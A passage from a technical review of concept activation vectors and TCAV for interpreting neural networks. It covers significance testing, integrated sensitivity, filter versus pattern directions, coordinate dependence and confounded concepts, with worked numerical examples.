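with a step length $\alpha$ of 10 in their experiments. To test this, they trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples. They then changed each image's contrast by 3 per cent and recorded the effect on the prediction. Given two images, the finite step identified the one more sensitive to contrast 92 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for TCAV's sensitivity. At three later layers TCAV managed 68 to 70 per cent.

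Pfau and colleagues attribute the gap to the failure of the linear approximation, but some of the improvement may come from measuring the size of the effect rather than from taking a longer step. They describe their TCAV measure as cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradient. With a step of only 0.1, their method still ordered 81 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the average change grew in proportion to the step up to a length of 10, as it would if the network were linear over that range.

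### What the significance test shows

The significance test can reject a direction that depends on which random photographs the analyst drew, as it did for dots in GoogLeNet. The random photographs change between runs, but the photographs that define the concept stay the same. If the striped examples also have unusually high contrast, each classifier can learn to detect contrast rather than stripes, and the result can still pass the test.

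A CAV can capture something besides the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked photographs of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. The association is reasonable, but a high score for "CEO" could reflect a response to suits.

The t-test is also easy to pass. TCAV scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot be much more than 0.5, and the standard error of an average over 500 runs is at most about 0.022. An average score of 0.56 therefore differs significantly from 0.5, however much the individual scores vary.

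Pfau and colleagues tested concepts that they expected to be irrelevant, such as texture for great white sharks and colour for aprons. Under TCAV's t-test, all of them were significant at every layer tested. Their alternative is a permutation test, which involves shuffling the labels of the concept examples, training CAVs on the shuffled data, and checking how often these CAVs score at least as far from neutral as the real one.

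| Test, for texture and great white sharks | Finite step: declared significant (%) | TCAV sensitivity: declared significant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93 | 100 |
| Random directions | 40 | 80 |
| Permutation test | 13 | 60 |

After a correction for testing many concepts and layers, the finite step with the permutation test gave no false positives. Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels do not follow a normal distribution and vary more than the t-test assumes. GoogLeNet may use texture to recognise sharks, so some of the t-test's "false" positives might be real. Still, a test that never rejects a concept cannot separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. A stricter test also doesn't show what the direction represents, because a confounded direction can differ clearly from directions based on shuffled labels.

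### Adding up the effect along a path

Schrouff and colleagues designed integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) to deal with saturation and with the loss of information about size. It adds up the sensitivity along a straight line from a baseline $a'$ to the activations $a$:

$$\text{ICS}(a, a') = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt.$$

The baseline can be the activations for a blank white or black image. Another choice is $a' = a - \lambda v$, which moves the activations away from the concept by a distance $\lambda$. The integral then has a simple solution:

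$$\text{ICS} = h_{l,k}(a) - h_{l,k}(a - \lambda v).$$

ICS is the effect of editing the activations, such as by overwriting $v \cdot a$. In the saturated example, moving from $z = -2$ to $z = 6$ gives an ICS of 0.88, whereas the derivative was 0.0025. The analyst averages ICS over the photographs of a class, so a tiny effect on every zebra gives an average close to 0 instead of a score of 1.

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on a dataset that Yang and Kim had built by pasting objects, such as dogs, into scenes, such as bedrooms. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. On images without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91 per cent to 10 per cent, which is chance level, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94 per cent to 95.5 per cent. A good method should therefore give "dog" a high score in the object network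 and a neutral score in the scene network.

Schrouff and colleagues trained their own pair of networks on these images. For each concept, they took its score for the matching class in the network that needed it and subtracted its highest score for any class in the other network. The ideal difference is 0.5 for TCAV (1 minus a neutral 0.5), while a larger difference is always better for ICS. The table gives the median difference for the last layer of a ResNet50, with the 95 per cent interval over repeated samples in brackets.

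| Concept | TCAV | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Backpack | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |

Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts tended to be 0 or 1, and could flip between the two when they resampled the data. Taking the highest score over ten classes makes a score of 1 more likely, since a single class with positive sensitivities is enough. They saw the same failure in a network that classified coloured bars by orientation, where TCAV found colour significant although the network hardly used it.

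ICS and TCAV also gave different results for natural images. For zebras, the low TCAV scores for dots and zigzags suggest that both concepts lower the network's score for the class, but their ICS values overlapped with those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. For a basketball class, perceived gender and race had TCAV scores of 0.85 and 0.91, but their ICS values were also no different from those of the shuffled-label CAVs. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network unbiased. The classifier for race was only 75 per cent accurate, so its direction may have been too inaccurate to reveal an effect.

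Seeing ICS values for individual images helped people predict a network's labels. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners whether a network would label an image "zebra". The participants were right 69 per cent of the time without explanations, 65 per cent with average ICS values for the class, and 82 per cent when they also saw the values for each image.

The choice of baseline remains a problem. With a small $\lambda$ every concept seems unimportant, and with a large one almost any direction can change the prediction. In the five-photograph example, the average ICS is 0.32 for $\lambda = 1$ and −0.32 for $\lambda = 2$, so even its sign depends on $\lambda$. ICS also works poorly in wide early layers, where a small set of images does not determine a direction well. For "dog" at an earlier layer of ResNet50, the difference between the two networks was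 about zero.

A better measure of a direction's effect does not make the direction represent the concept. Schrouff and colleagues state that moving activations away from a CAV is not the same as estimating the concept's causal effect, because there may be no real image that produces the edited activations. They also found inputs that looked identical to the original and did not change the network's prediction, but reversed the CAV classifier's output for the concept.

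### Replacing the sign count with a smooth score

TCAV scores can also vary from run to run because each CAV depends on a random sample. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and they found the same pattern in experiments on images, text and tabular data. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as $N$ grew.

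Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs with a sensitivity close to zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, each estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, and a larger sample brings the estimates closer to zero without changing those odds. Averaging the scores from $s$ independent runs does reduce the variance, by a factor of $s$. For a fixed total number of random examples, they therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score, and one large sample for a stable direction.

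Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead use all the examples to train a single CAV and replace the sign count with a smooth function. Let $\tau(x)$ be the standard deviation of the sensitivity $S(x)$ over repeated samples of training examples for the CAV. The score for a class is the average of

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa \, \frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the function rises from 0 to 1. An input with a sensitivity near zero now contributes about ½ instead of flipping between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1$, and assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A smaller $\kappa$, equal to $1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected score as averaging $s$ runs on separate parts of the data. For a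 neutral concept its variance is about a third lower.

If $\tau$ is 0.4 for all five photographs in the example, the terms for $\kappa = 1$ are 1.00, 1.00, 0.31, 0.84 and 0.01, and the score is 0.63. With 100 times as many training examples, $\tau$ would fall to 0.04 and the score would return to 0.6, the value obtained by counting signs alone. The smooth score thus measures confidence in the sign of an effect, not its size, so with enough examples a tiny positive effect on every zebra would still give a score close to 1.

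Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, drawing new training examples 250 times for each setting. The smooth scores varied less than ordinary TCAV scores but ranked the concepts in almost the same order. The choice of examples used to define the concept made a larger difference. The researchers compared a direction estimated from all the birds with one that weighted each species equally, to keep an attribute common in certain species from standing in for those species. The two directions could give considerably different fractions of positive sensitivities for the same attribute and class, and smoothing cannot correct for that.

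## Choosing among directions that separate the same examples

All the scores in the previous section depend on a direction, and an analyst can choose among many directions for the same concept, layer and photographs. Two directions can classify the photographs equally well and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network uses the concept.

A CAV is perpendicular to a probe's boundary, and many boundaries can separate the same examples. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and the analyst has 60 photographs. The differences between the photographs' activation vectors span at most 59 dimensions, which leaves at least 4,037 dimensions perpendicular to all of them. If $u$ is any vector in those dimensions, $u \cdot a$ has the same value for every photograph. Replacing the weight vector $w$ with $w + u$ therefore adds a constant to the probe's output, and adjusting $b$ removes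 it. The new probe gives the same output as the old one for every photograph, but a long enough $u$ can make the two weight vectors almost perpendicular.

Training software usually chooses among these directions with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of $w$ to the loss. Among weight vectors that fit the examples equally well, the penalty selects the shortest. But the length of $w$ is unrelated to how the later layers use the activations.

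With enough examples and some overlap between the groups, a method such as logistic regression has a single best boundary, but the vector perpendicular to it may not point in the direction the concept moves the activations. The brain-imaging paper *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a hypothetical example in which one measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and another records only the noise. Adding the two gives the quantity exactly, so the best linear predictor weights them equally, even though the noise is unrelated to the quantity.

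### Filter and pattern directions

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues gave neuroscientists a way to tell such noise-cancelling weights from real signals. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues applied this method to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). They distinguish the filter direction, which is a classifier's weight vector, from the pattern direction, which is the average shift in the activations when the concept is present.

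Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean activations with and without the concept. The pattern direction is

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

To derive the filter direction, suppose the activations have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ within each group. This matrix lists the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. Along a weight vector $w$, the gap between the group means is $w \cdot d$ and the variance within each group is $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good classifier needs a wide gap and a small variance, so it should maximise

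$$\frac{(w \cdot d)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\Sigma w$ must be proportional to $d$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d.$$

The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Otherwise, the inverse covariance matrix usually turns the filter away from the pattern, towards combinations of activations in which the noise cancels.

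Pahde and colleagues describe the same contrast as two regressions. A filter predicts the concept label from the activations, while a pattern predicts the activations from the label. For labels of 0 and 1, the slope from regressing each activation on the label is exactly the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

An analyst who already has a filter can convert it. The formula of Haufe and colleagues, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to find the brain areas that contributed to a decoder's decisions, is for a single direction

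$$\text{pattern} = \frac{\Sigma_a w}{w^\top \Sigma_a w}.$$

Here $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix of the activations from both groups together, and the denominator is the variance of the probe's output. The result points along $d$ if $w$ is the filter derived above. If $w$ comes from a classifier trained with a penalty or a different loss, the result may point only approximately along $d$.

### A concept with no effect

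Suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes raise $a_1$ by 1 on average and leave $a_2$ unchanged, so $d = (1, 0)$. Brightness affects both activations. Within each group, each activation has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The network's output is $a_2$, so stripes have no effect on it.

On its own, $a_2$ carries no information about stripes. But it helps a probe predict how much of $a_1$ comes from brightness, and subtracting that part makes the stripes easier to detect. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

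$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the filter direction is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. Along it, the gap between the groups is still 1, but the variance within each group falls from 1 to 0.36.

For equally large groups with normal distributions, a probe with its boundary halfway between the means has an accuracy of

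$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used in the smooth TCAV score. The filter is right about 80 per cent of the time and the pattern about 69 per cent.

The gradient of the output is $(0, 1)$ for every photograph. The table gives the sensitivity along each direction, with the direction rescaled to length 1. It also includes a second case, in which the correlation is −0.8.

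| Correlation | Direction | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Filter, (1, −0.8) | 80 | −0.62 | 0 |
| −0.8 | Filter, (1, 0.8) | 80 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.8 or −0.8 | Pattern, (1, 0) | 69 | 0 | 0 |

With the filter direction, TCAV indicates that stripes lower the output for every photograph in one case and raise it for every photograph in the other, although stripes do neither. The sign of the score comes entirely from the correlation between the two activations.

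The remedies from the previous section do not correct this. Repeated runs with enough examples give nearly the same filter each time, so the wrong score passes a significance test. A finite step does not help either, because a step along $(1, -0.8)$ does lower the output. The calculation is correct for that direction, but stripes do not move the activations along it.

The conversion formula recovers the pattern. With equally large groups and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of $a_1$ over all the photographs is 1.25, so $\Sigma_a w = (1.25 - 0.64,\ 0.8 - 0.8) = (0.61, 0)$. Dividing by the variance of the probe's output, which is also 0.61, gives $(1, 0)$.

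Even with the pattern direction, the TCAV score is misleading here. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero gives a score of 0, the same score as a concept that lowers the output. In practice, an estimated direction will differ slightly from $(1, 0)$. With 50 photographs in each group, the estimated shift in $a_2$ has a standard error of 0.2, and each run is equally likely to give a score of 0 or 1. The analyst has to look at the size of the sensitivity to see that it is close to zero.

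### Tests with known concepts

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on images in which they controlled the concept. They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin dataset. In a set of hand X-rays for estimating bone age, they brightened 20 per cent of the images from one of five age groups. They also generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, while the other parts varied at random.

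To find the true direction, they made pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and recorded the difference in activations within each pair. For the birds, they replaced the defining part with a random alternative. They then compared these differences with the pattern direction and with the weight vector of a support vector machine, the most common source of filter CAVs.

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern direction had a higher cosine similarity to the true direction than the filter did. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

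The alignment test favours the pattern direction because averaging the differences between paired images gives a difference of means, which is also what the pattern method estimates. The TCAV scores are more independent evidence. Only the defining part identifies a bird's class, so a network that classifies the birds well must use that part, and the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues calculated the distance from 0.5 at the last convolutional layer of three networks and averaged it over the ten classes. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern direction reached the maximum distance, but not all of the filters from four kinds of linear classifier did. For ResNet18, every direction reached it.

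Sensitivity maps suggest a reason for the difference. For one wing concept in VGG16, the filter direction gave a positive sensitivity on the wing but a larger negative total elsewhere in the image, so the overall sign was wrong. In ResNet18, sensitivity was positive across the whole image, so noise was less likely to reverse the overall sign. One weakness of the measure is that a score of 0 would also count as perfect, because it is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1.

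Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to correct networks that had learned a shortcut. They continued training with an extra penalty on the squared sensitivity along the concept direction. The table gives accuracy on skin images after they added a timestamp to every image.

| Network | Before correction (%) | Corrected with filters (%) | Corrected with the pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28 | 30 to 37 | 69 |
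| ResNet18 | 54 | 54 to 60 | 73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55 | 54 to 55 | 61 |

This is good evidence that the pattern direction captured more of what the timestamp did to the activations. In ResNet18, however, the correction lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 84 to 76 per cent. The pattern also did worse than the filter from logistic regression for ResNet18 on brightened X-rays, with 67 per cent accuracy compared with 74 per cent.

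Pahde and colleagues consider filters better for deciding whether a concept is present in a particular image. One application is a concept bottleneck built on a trained network, which converts the network's activations into scores for named concepts and classifies the input from those scores. The bottleneck needs an accurate boundary, and its final classifier can compensate for a direction that differs from the pattern.

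### Random seeds, penalties and reference examples

Filter directions also depend on choices that have little to do with the concept. In two-dimensional simulations, Pahde and colleagues used different random seeds to draw samples from the same two overlapping groups. The direction of a support vector machine changed from sample to sample, while the pattern direction stayed close to the true one.

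The strength of the penalty matters too. For least-squares regression with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the filter direction becomes

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the stripes example with a correlation of 0.8, this gives $(1, -0.8/(1+\lambda))$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Filter direction | Accuracy (%) | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 80 | 0 |
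| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 76 | 0 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 70 | 0 |

A stronger penalty moves the filter towards the pattern, because $\lambda I$ outweighs the correlations in $\Sigma$. But the weight on $a_2$ stays negative for every finite $\lambda$, so the TCAV score does not change. An analyst who got the same score with several penalties might wrongly take the agreement as confirmation.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the penalty, the layer and the scaling of the activations affect how much a CAV varies between samples, but not the $1/N$ trend described earlier. In their experiments on tabular data, the difference of means varied least for a given amount of computing time. They recommend this method to anyone who needs a stable direction, and cite an earlier estimate that it is about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression.

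Wenkmann and Garreau also report that CAVs from different methods were very similar, which is hard to reconcile with the gap that Pahde and colleagues measured. Strong penalties may partly explain the difference, since they pull filters towards the pattern. The correlations between activations may also differ across networks and concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau studied stability and did not try to determine which method gives the most useful direction. A stable estimate can still be wrong for the purpose. In the stripes example, adding data makes the unpenalised filter converge on $(1, -0.8)$.

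The examples without the concept affect both kinds of direction. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) treats a CAV as a random vector whose distribution depends on both the concept and the non-concept examples. It shows that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples, and it exploits this in an adversarial attack. The pattern direction $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ also depends on this choice, because $\mu_0$ is the mean of the non-concept examples. The difference of means includes any other difference between the two sets, such as a second concept that often occurs with the first.

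### The same concept at different layers

An analyst must also choose a layer, and directions at different layers need not have the same effect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give a strict definition of consistency. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_1$ of one layer into the activations $a_2$ of a later one. Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ stand for whole lists of activations. Two concept vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

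$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2.$$

Adding $v_1$ at the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect on the output as adding $v_2$ at the later one.

If $f$ only multiplies by a matrix $M$ and adds a constant, $v_2 = M v_1$ satisfies the definition. Most networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Suppose $f$ is that step alone, applied to a single activation. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the result at 0, so no single $v_2$ can match both changes.

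Nicolson and colleagues conclude that concept vectors cannot in general be consistent across layers, and recommend calculating them at several. If stripes have a high TCAV score at one layer and a low one at another, the two vectors may represent different changes, so the network has not necessarily started or stopped using stripes in between. Agreement across layers is some reassurance, but a confounded set of photographs can mislead the analyst at every layer.

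### Coordinates and inner products

The filter and the pattern also behave differently when the units of the activations change. Suppose the output in the stripes example is $a_1 + a_2$ instead of $a_2$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$, and its dot product with the filter $(1, -0.8)$ is 0.2, so the TCAV score is 1. Halving $a_2$ and doubling the next layer's weight on it leaves every prediction the same. But the gradient becomes $(1, 2)$, and the filter that makes the same classifications becomes $(1, -1.6)$. Their dot product is −2.2, so the TCAV score is 0.

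With the pattern $(1, 0)$, the dot product is 1 in both versions. In general, if $a' = Ma$ for an invertible matrix $M$, a shift $d$ in the activations becomes $Md$, while the gradient and the weights of an unpenalised probe are both multiplied by $M^{-\top}$, the inverse of the transpose. The two matrices cancel in the dot product of the gradient with a shift, but not in its dot product with the probe's weights.

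Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that shifts and probe weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Computing the difference of means doesn't require an inner product, but applying an L2 penalty does, because the penalty measures the length of the probe's weight vector $w$. The resulting probe therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

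For language models, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not determine the inner product. Such a model turns a text $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, has another vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$, and predicts

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

Multiplying every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix and every $\lambda(x)$ by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But it can change the angle between two concept directions, so the Euclidean angle between them need not reflect how the model behaves.

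Park and colleagues propose an inner product in which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and its gender, are perpendicular. Under further assumptions, they estimate it from the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average difference between pairs such as "queen" and "king", the direction to add to the text vector is

$$\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma.$$

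This resembles the filter formula but serves the opposite purpose. The word difference $\bar\gamma$ acts as a probe on text vectors, and multiplying it by the inverse covariance of the word vectors, not of the activations, gives a direction for changing the text vectors.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the directions for most pairs of 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. Adding the male-to-female direction raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but hardly changed the probability of "King" relative to "king". After the text "Long live the", adding enough of this direction made "queen" the most likely next word.

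The intervention results support the direction more strongly than the angles do. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not, and random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The assumptions also allow a family of inner products, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest without a principle that singles it out. Their theory covers the vectors that the model uses directly to compute next-word probabilities. They leave the intermediate layers, where analysts usually train probes, to future work.

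Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe's weight vector directly to the activations a "type mismatch". Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation vector into the average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, then adds the probe's weight vector to that average and converts the result back. They prove that, for a given change in the probe's output, dual steering changes the predicted distribution as little as possible by one standard measure. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains", direct addition shifted probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it straight from one verb form to the other.

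## Separating a concept from others that occur with it

Even a pattern direction can represent more than one concept. If most of the striped examples show animals on grass, the "stripes" direction will also partly represent animals and grass.

### Where the correlation comes from

Stripes and grassland can occur together in the network's training photographs, in the examples that define the stripes direction, and in the auditing data. Each correlation leads to a different mistake.

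If nearly all the zebras in the training photographs stood on grass, training did little to make the network distinguish stripes from grass, and it may represent both along nearly the same direction. Moving an activation along that direction then also changes the information about grass that reaches later layers. The analyst may attribute to stripes an effect caused by grass, even if the concept examples were well chosen.

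The concept examples can mislead even when the network represents the two concepts separately. Suppose stripes raise $a_1$ by 1, grass raises $a_2$ by 1, and the output is $a_2$, so the network uses only grass. If 90 per cent of the striped examples show grass, compared with 10 per cent of the others, the pattern direction is

$$d = (1,\ 0.9 - 0.1) = (1,\ 0.8).$$

The sensitivity along $d$ is positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1 even though stripes have no effect. A linear probe has the same problem because grass helps it predict stripes.

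The auditing data can mislead even when the direction is correct. Suppose the output is $a_1 a_2$, so stripes raise the output only on grass. The sensitivity along the true stripes direction, $(1, 0)$, is $a_2$. If every zebra in the auditing data stands on grass, the TCAV score is 1, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that stripes would raise the output for a zebra in a stable.

### Entangled directions

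Nicolson and colleagues give a formal definition of a direction that stands for more than its label. Let $v_1$ be the direction for one concept, and let $A_2^+$ and $A_2^-$ be the activations for examples with and without a second concept. The direction is entangled with the second concept if

$$a^+ \cdot v_1 > a^- \cdot v_1 \quad \text{for every } a^+ \in A_2^+ \text{ and } a^- \in A_2^-.$$

This means $v_1$ would be a perfect probe for the second concept. That is a strict condition, since the classifiers behind CAVs are usually only 80 to 95 per cent accurate on their own concept, so in practice concepts are entangled to different degrees.

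Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of synthetic images, to study the effects of concepts occurring together. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the network has to identify which combinations are present, such as "striped triangles". The researchers trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be blue or green. In the third, all triangles were red, and no other objects were.

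The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two "red" directions trained with different random images.

For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers in the first version, but red also had a high score in the second. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in a test set of 5,000 images, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red. They attribute red's high score to the overlap between the two directions.

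However, the network could have used red as extra evidence for a triangle and still achieved perfect accuracy, because every red object in the second version was a triangle. Testing this would require red squares or circles, which that version excluded. The concept examples also contained only combinations that occurred in the dataset, so the red examples for the second version showed only triangles. The overlap may therefore come from the network's training, from the concept examples, or from both.

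Mutually exclusive concepts often had directions with negative cosine similarity, so the direction for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

### Checking a direction against related concepts

An analyst can check for entanglement by training directions for related concepts and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair. In a ResNet-50 trained on natural images, Nicolson and colleagues found that the directions most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge examples stood next to a path or road, which would explain the similarity between "hedge" and "sidewalk". An analyst who notices this can choose photographs of hedges away from paths and roads.

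The analyst can also calculate $v_1 \cdot a$ for new examples of the related concept and for random images. In the first version of Elements, triangles and random images had similar values along the "red" direction, but in the other two versions triangles had higher values. For a probe's weight vector, this check is safer than comparing angles, because the angle between two weight vectors depends on the layer's coordinates and the probe's output does not.

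Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, extend the check to concepts that occupy several directions, which together form a subspace. They train a classifier to predict the second concept from the subspace alone, and call its error rate purity. They then remove the subspace from the activations, train another classifier on what is left, and call its error rate interference. A well-separated concept has high purity and low interference.

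The result depends on how the analyst finds the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues used two methods to find gender subspaces in BERT's activations for short biographies. Both subspaces preserved all the linearly detectable information about gender, but one method left substantial gender information outside its subspace, while the other left almost none. The network can store a concept redundantly, so a clean result for one subspace does not describe every place where the network stores it.

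### A caption that never occurred with the class

In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) showed that sensitivities can be misleading even when the auditing data is balanced. They trained the image classifier AlexNet on photographs of cats and dogs with captions that always named the right animal. To define the caption concept independently of the picture, they added captions to images whose pixels they had shuffled. Their auditing data contained all four combinations of animal and caption, and half of the captions were wrong.

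At the fifth layer, the sensitivity of "dog" along the direction for the caption "cat" was positive for every image. This would give a TCAV score of 1, which suggests that the word "cat" makes the network more likely to answer "dog". A non-linear concept classifier gave similar results.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili blame the use of derivatives. Another possible explanation is that the direction partly encoded something both captions shared, such as white letters. Every training image had white letters, so training did not determine how the network should respond to images without them.

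Their own method compares outputs instead of derivatives. It trains a copy of the network's later layers to detect the caption, then measures how consistently images classified as "dog" lack the caption "cat". The score was 0.96, where 0.5 means no measurable relationship. Because the auditing data paired captions with animals independently, this score is fairly good evidence that the caption affected the label. However, the caption detector started from the classifier's own weights, which may have made the two outputs more closely related.

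### Choosing better examples

The simplest remedy is to match the examples on the other concepts. In the grass example, comparing striped and plain animals that all stand on grass gives the correct direction, $(1, 0)$. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples from one class when looking for a confounding concept, so that the direction does not include the features that define the class. For example, an analyst looking for a photographer's watermark could compare zebra photographs with and without the watermark.

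Matching does not work for zebra stripes, because an analyst will find almost no zebras without them. Striped and plain shirts are easy to match, but stripes on a shirt may not change the activations in the same way as stripes on a zebra. Matching also controls only for the differences the analyst thought of. A shared set of negative examples can introduce similarities, which Nicolson and colleagues suspect happened in a melanoma classifier.

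Kim and colleagues expected directions for related concepts to overlap, and they used relative concept vectors to make finer distinctions. For the zebra textures, they trained a classifier to distinguish each texture from the others, so features that all the textures share, such as a repeating pattern, did not help it.

The score then describes a contrast, not stripes alone. If stripes change the activations by $s$ and dots change them by $t$, the relative pattern direction is $s - t$ and the sensitivity is

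$$\nabla h \cdot s - \nabla h \cdot t.$$

This is positive if stripes have no effect and dots lower the zebra score. The direction also reflects any remaining difference between the two sets, such as more animals among the striped images.

### Changing the network or the labels

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the network so that each concept has its own axis. They replace one of the network's normalisation steps with

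$$a' = Q^\top W (a - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by $W$ removes the correlations between activations and gives each a variance of 1. The orthogonal matrix $Q$ then turns the axes so that examples of each concept have high values on the axis assigned to it.

After one more pass through the training data, the altered networks' accuracy at recognising scenes differed from the originals' by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues divided the similarity between examples of different concepts by the similarity between examples of the same concept. In a ResNet18, the average ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35.

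But whitening produces a new network, and the original may have used the concepts differently. Whitening also makes the axes uncorrelated, so if stripes and grass have a correlation of 0.8 in the data, at least one axis must differ from its concept. When Chen and colleagues whitened an early layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. They interpret this as the layer's simple approximation of an aeroplane. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) attribute it to confounding, because the method fits the axis to the average aeroplane example, which includes sky.

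Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, correct the concept labels instead. They treat an observed label $c$ as the sum of the concept's true value $d$ and the influence of a hidden confounder $u$, such as the lighting. If $u$ is independent of the class $y$, averaging the labels within each class leaves only a constant from the confounder:

$$c = d + h(u), \qquad E[c \mid y] = E[d \mid y] + \text{constant}.$$

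The class serves as an instrumental variable, meaning that it is related to the concept but not to the confounder. Bahadori and Heckerman train a network to predict these class averages from images and a second model to predict the class from the resulting concept values.

An annotator marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green (a value of 1) because of the colours and reflections in the photograph. The species average was 0.12, and the debiased network predicted 0.11. Across 200 species, the model's top five guesses included the correct species 49.3 per cent of the time, up from 39.5 per cent without debiasing.

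Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the corrected labels for TCAV too, but they tested them only on concept bottlenecks. The assumption about the confounder would be wrong for zebras on grassland, because grass is related to the class. Averaging would also give every zebra the same label for stripes, so the direction would separate whole classes and include whatever else distinguishes zebras from other animals.

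### Separating directions after training

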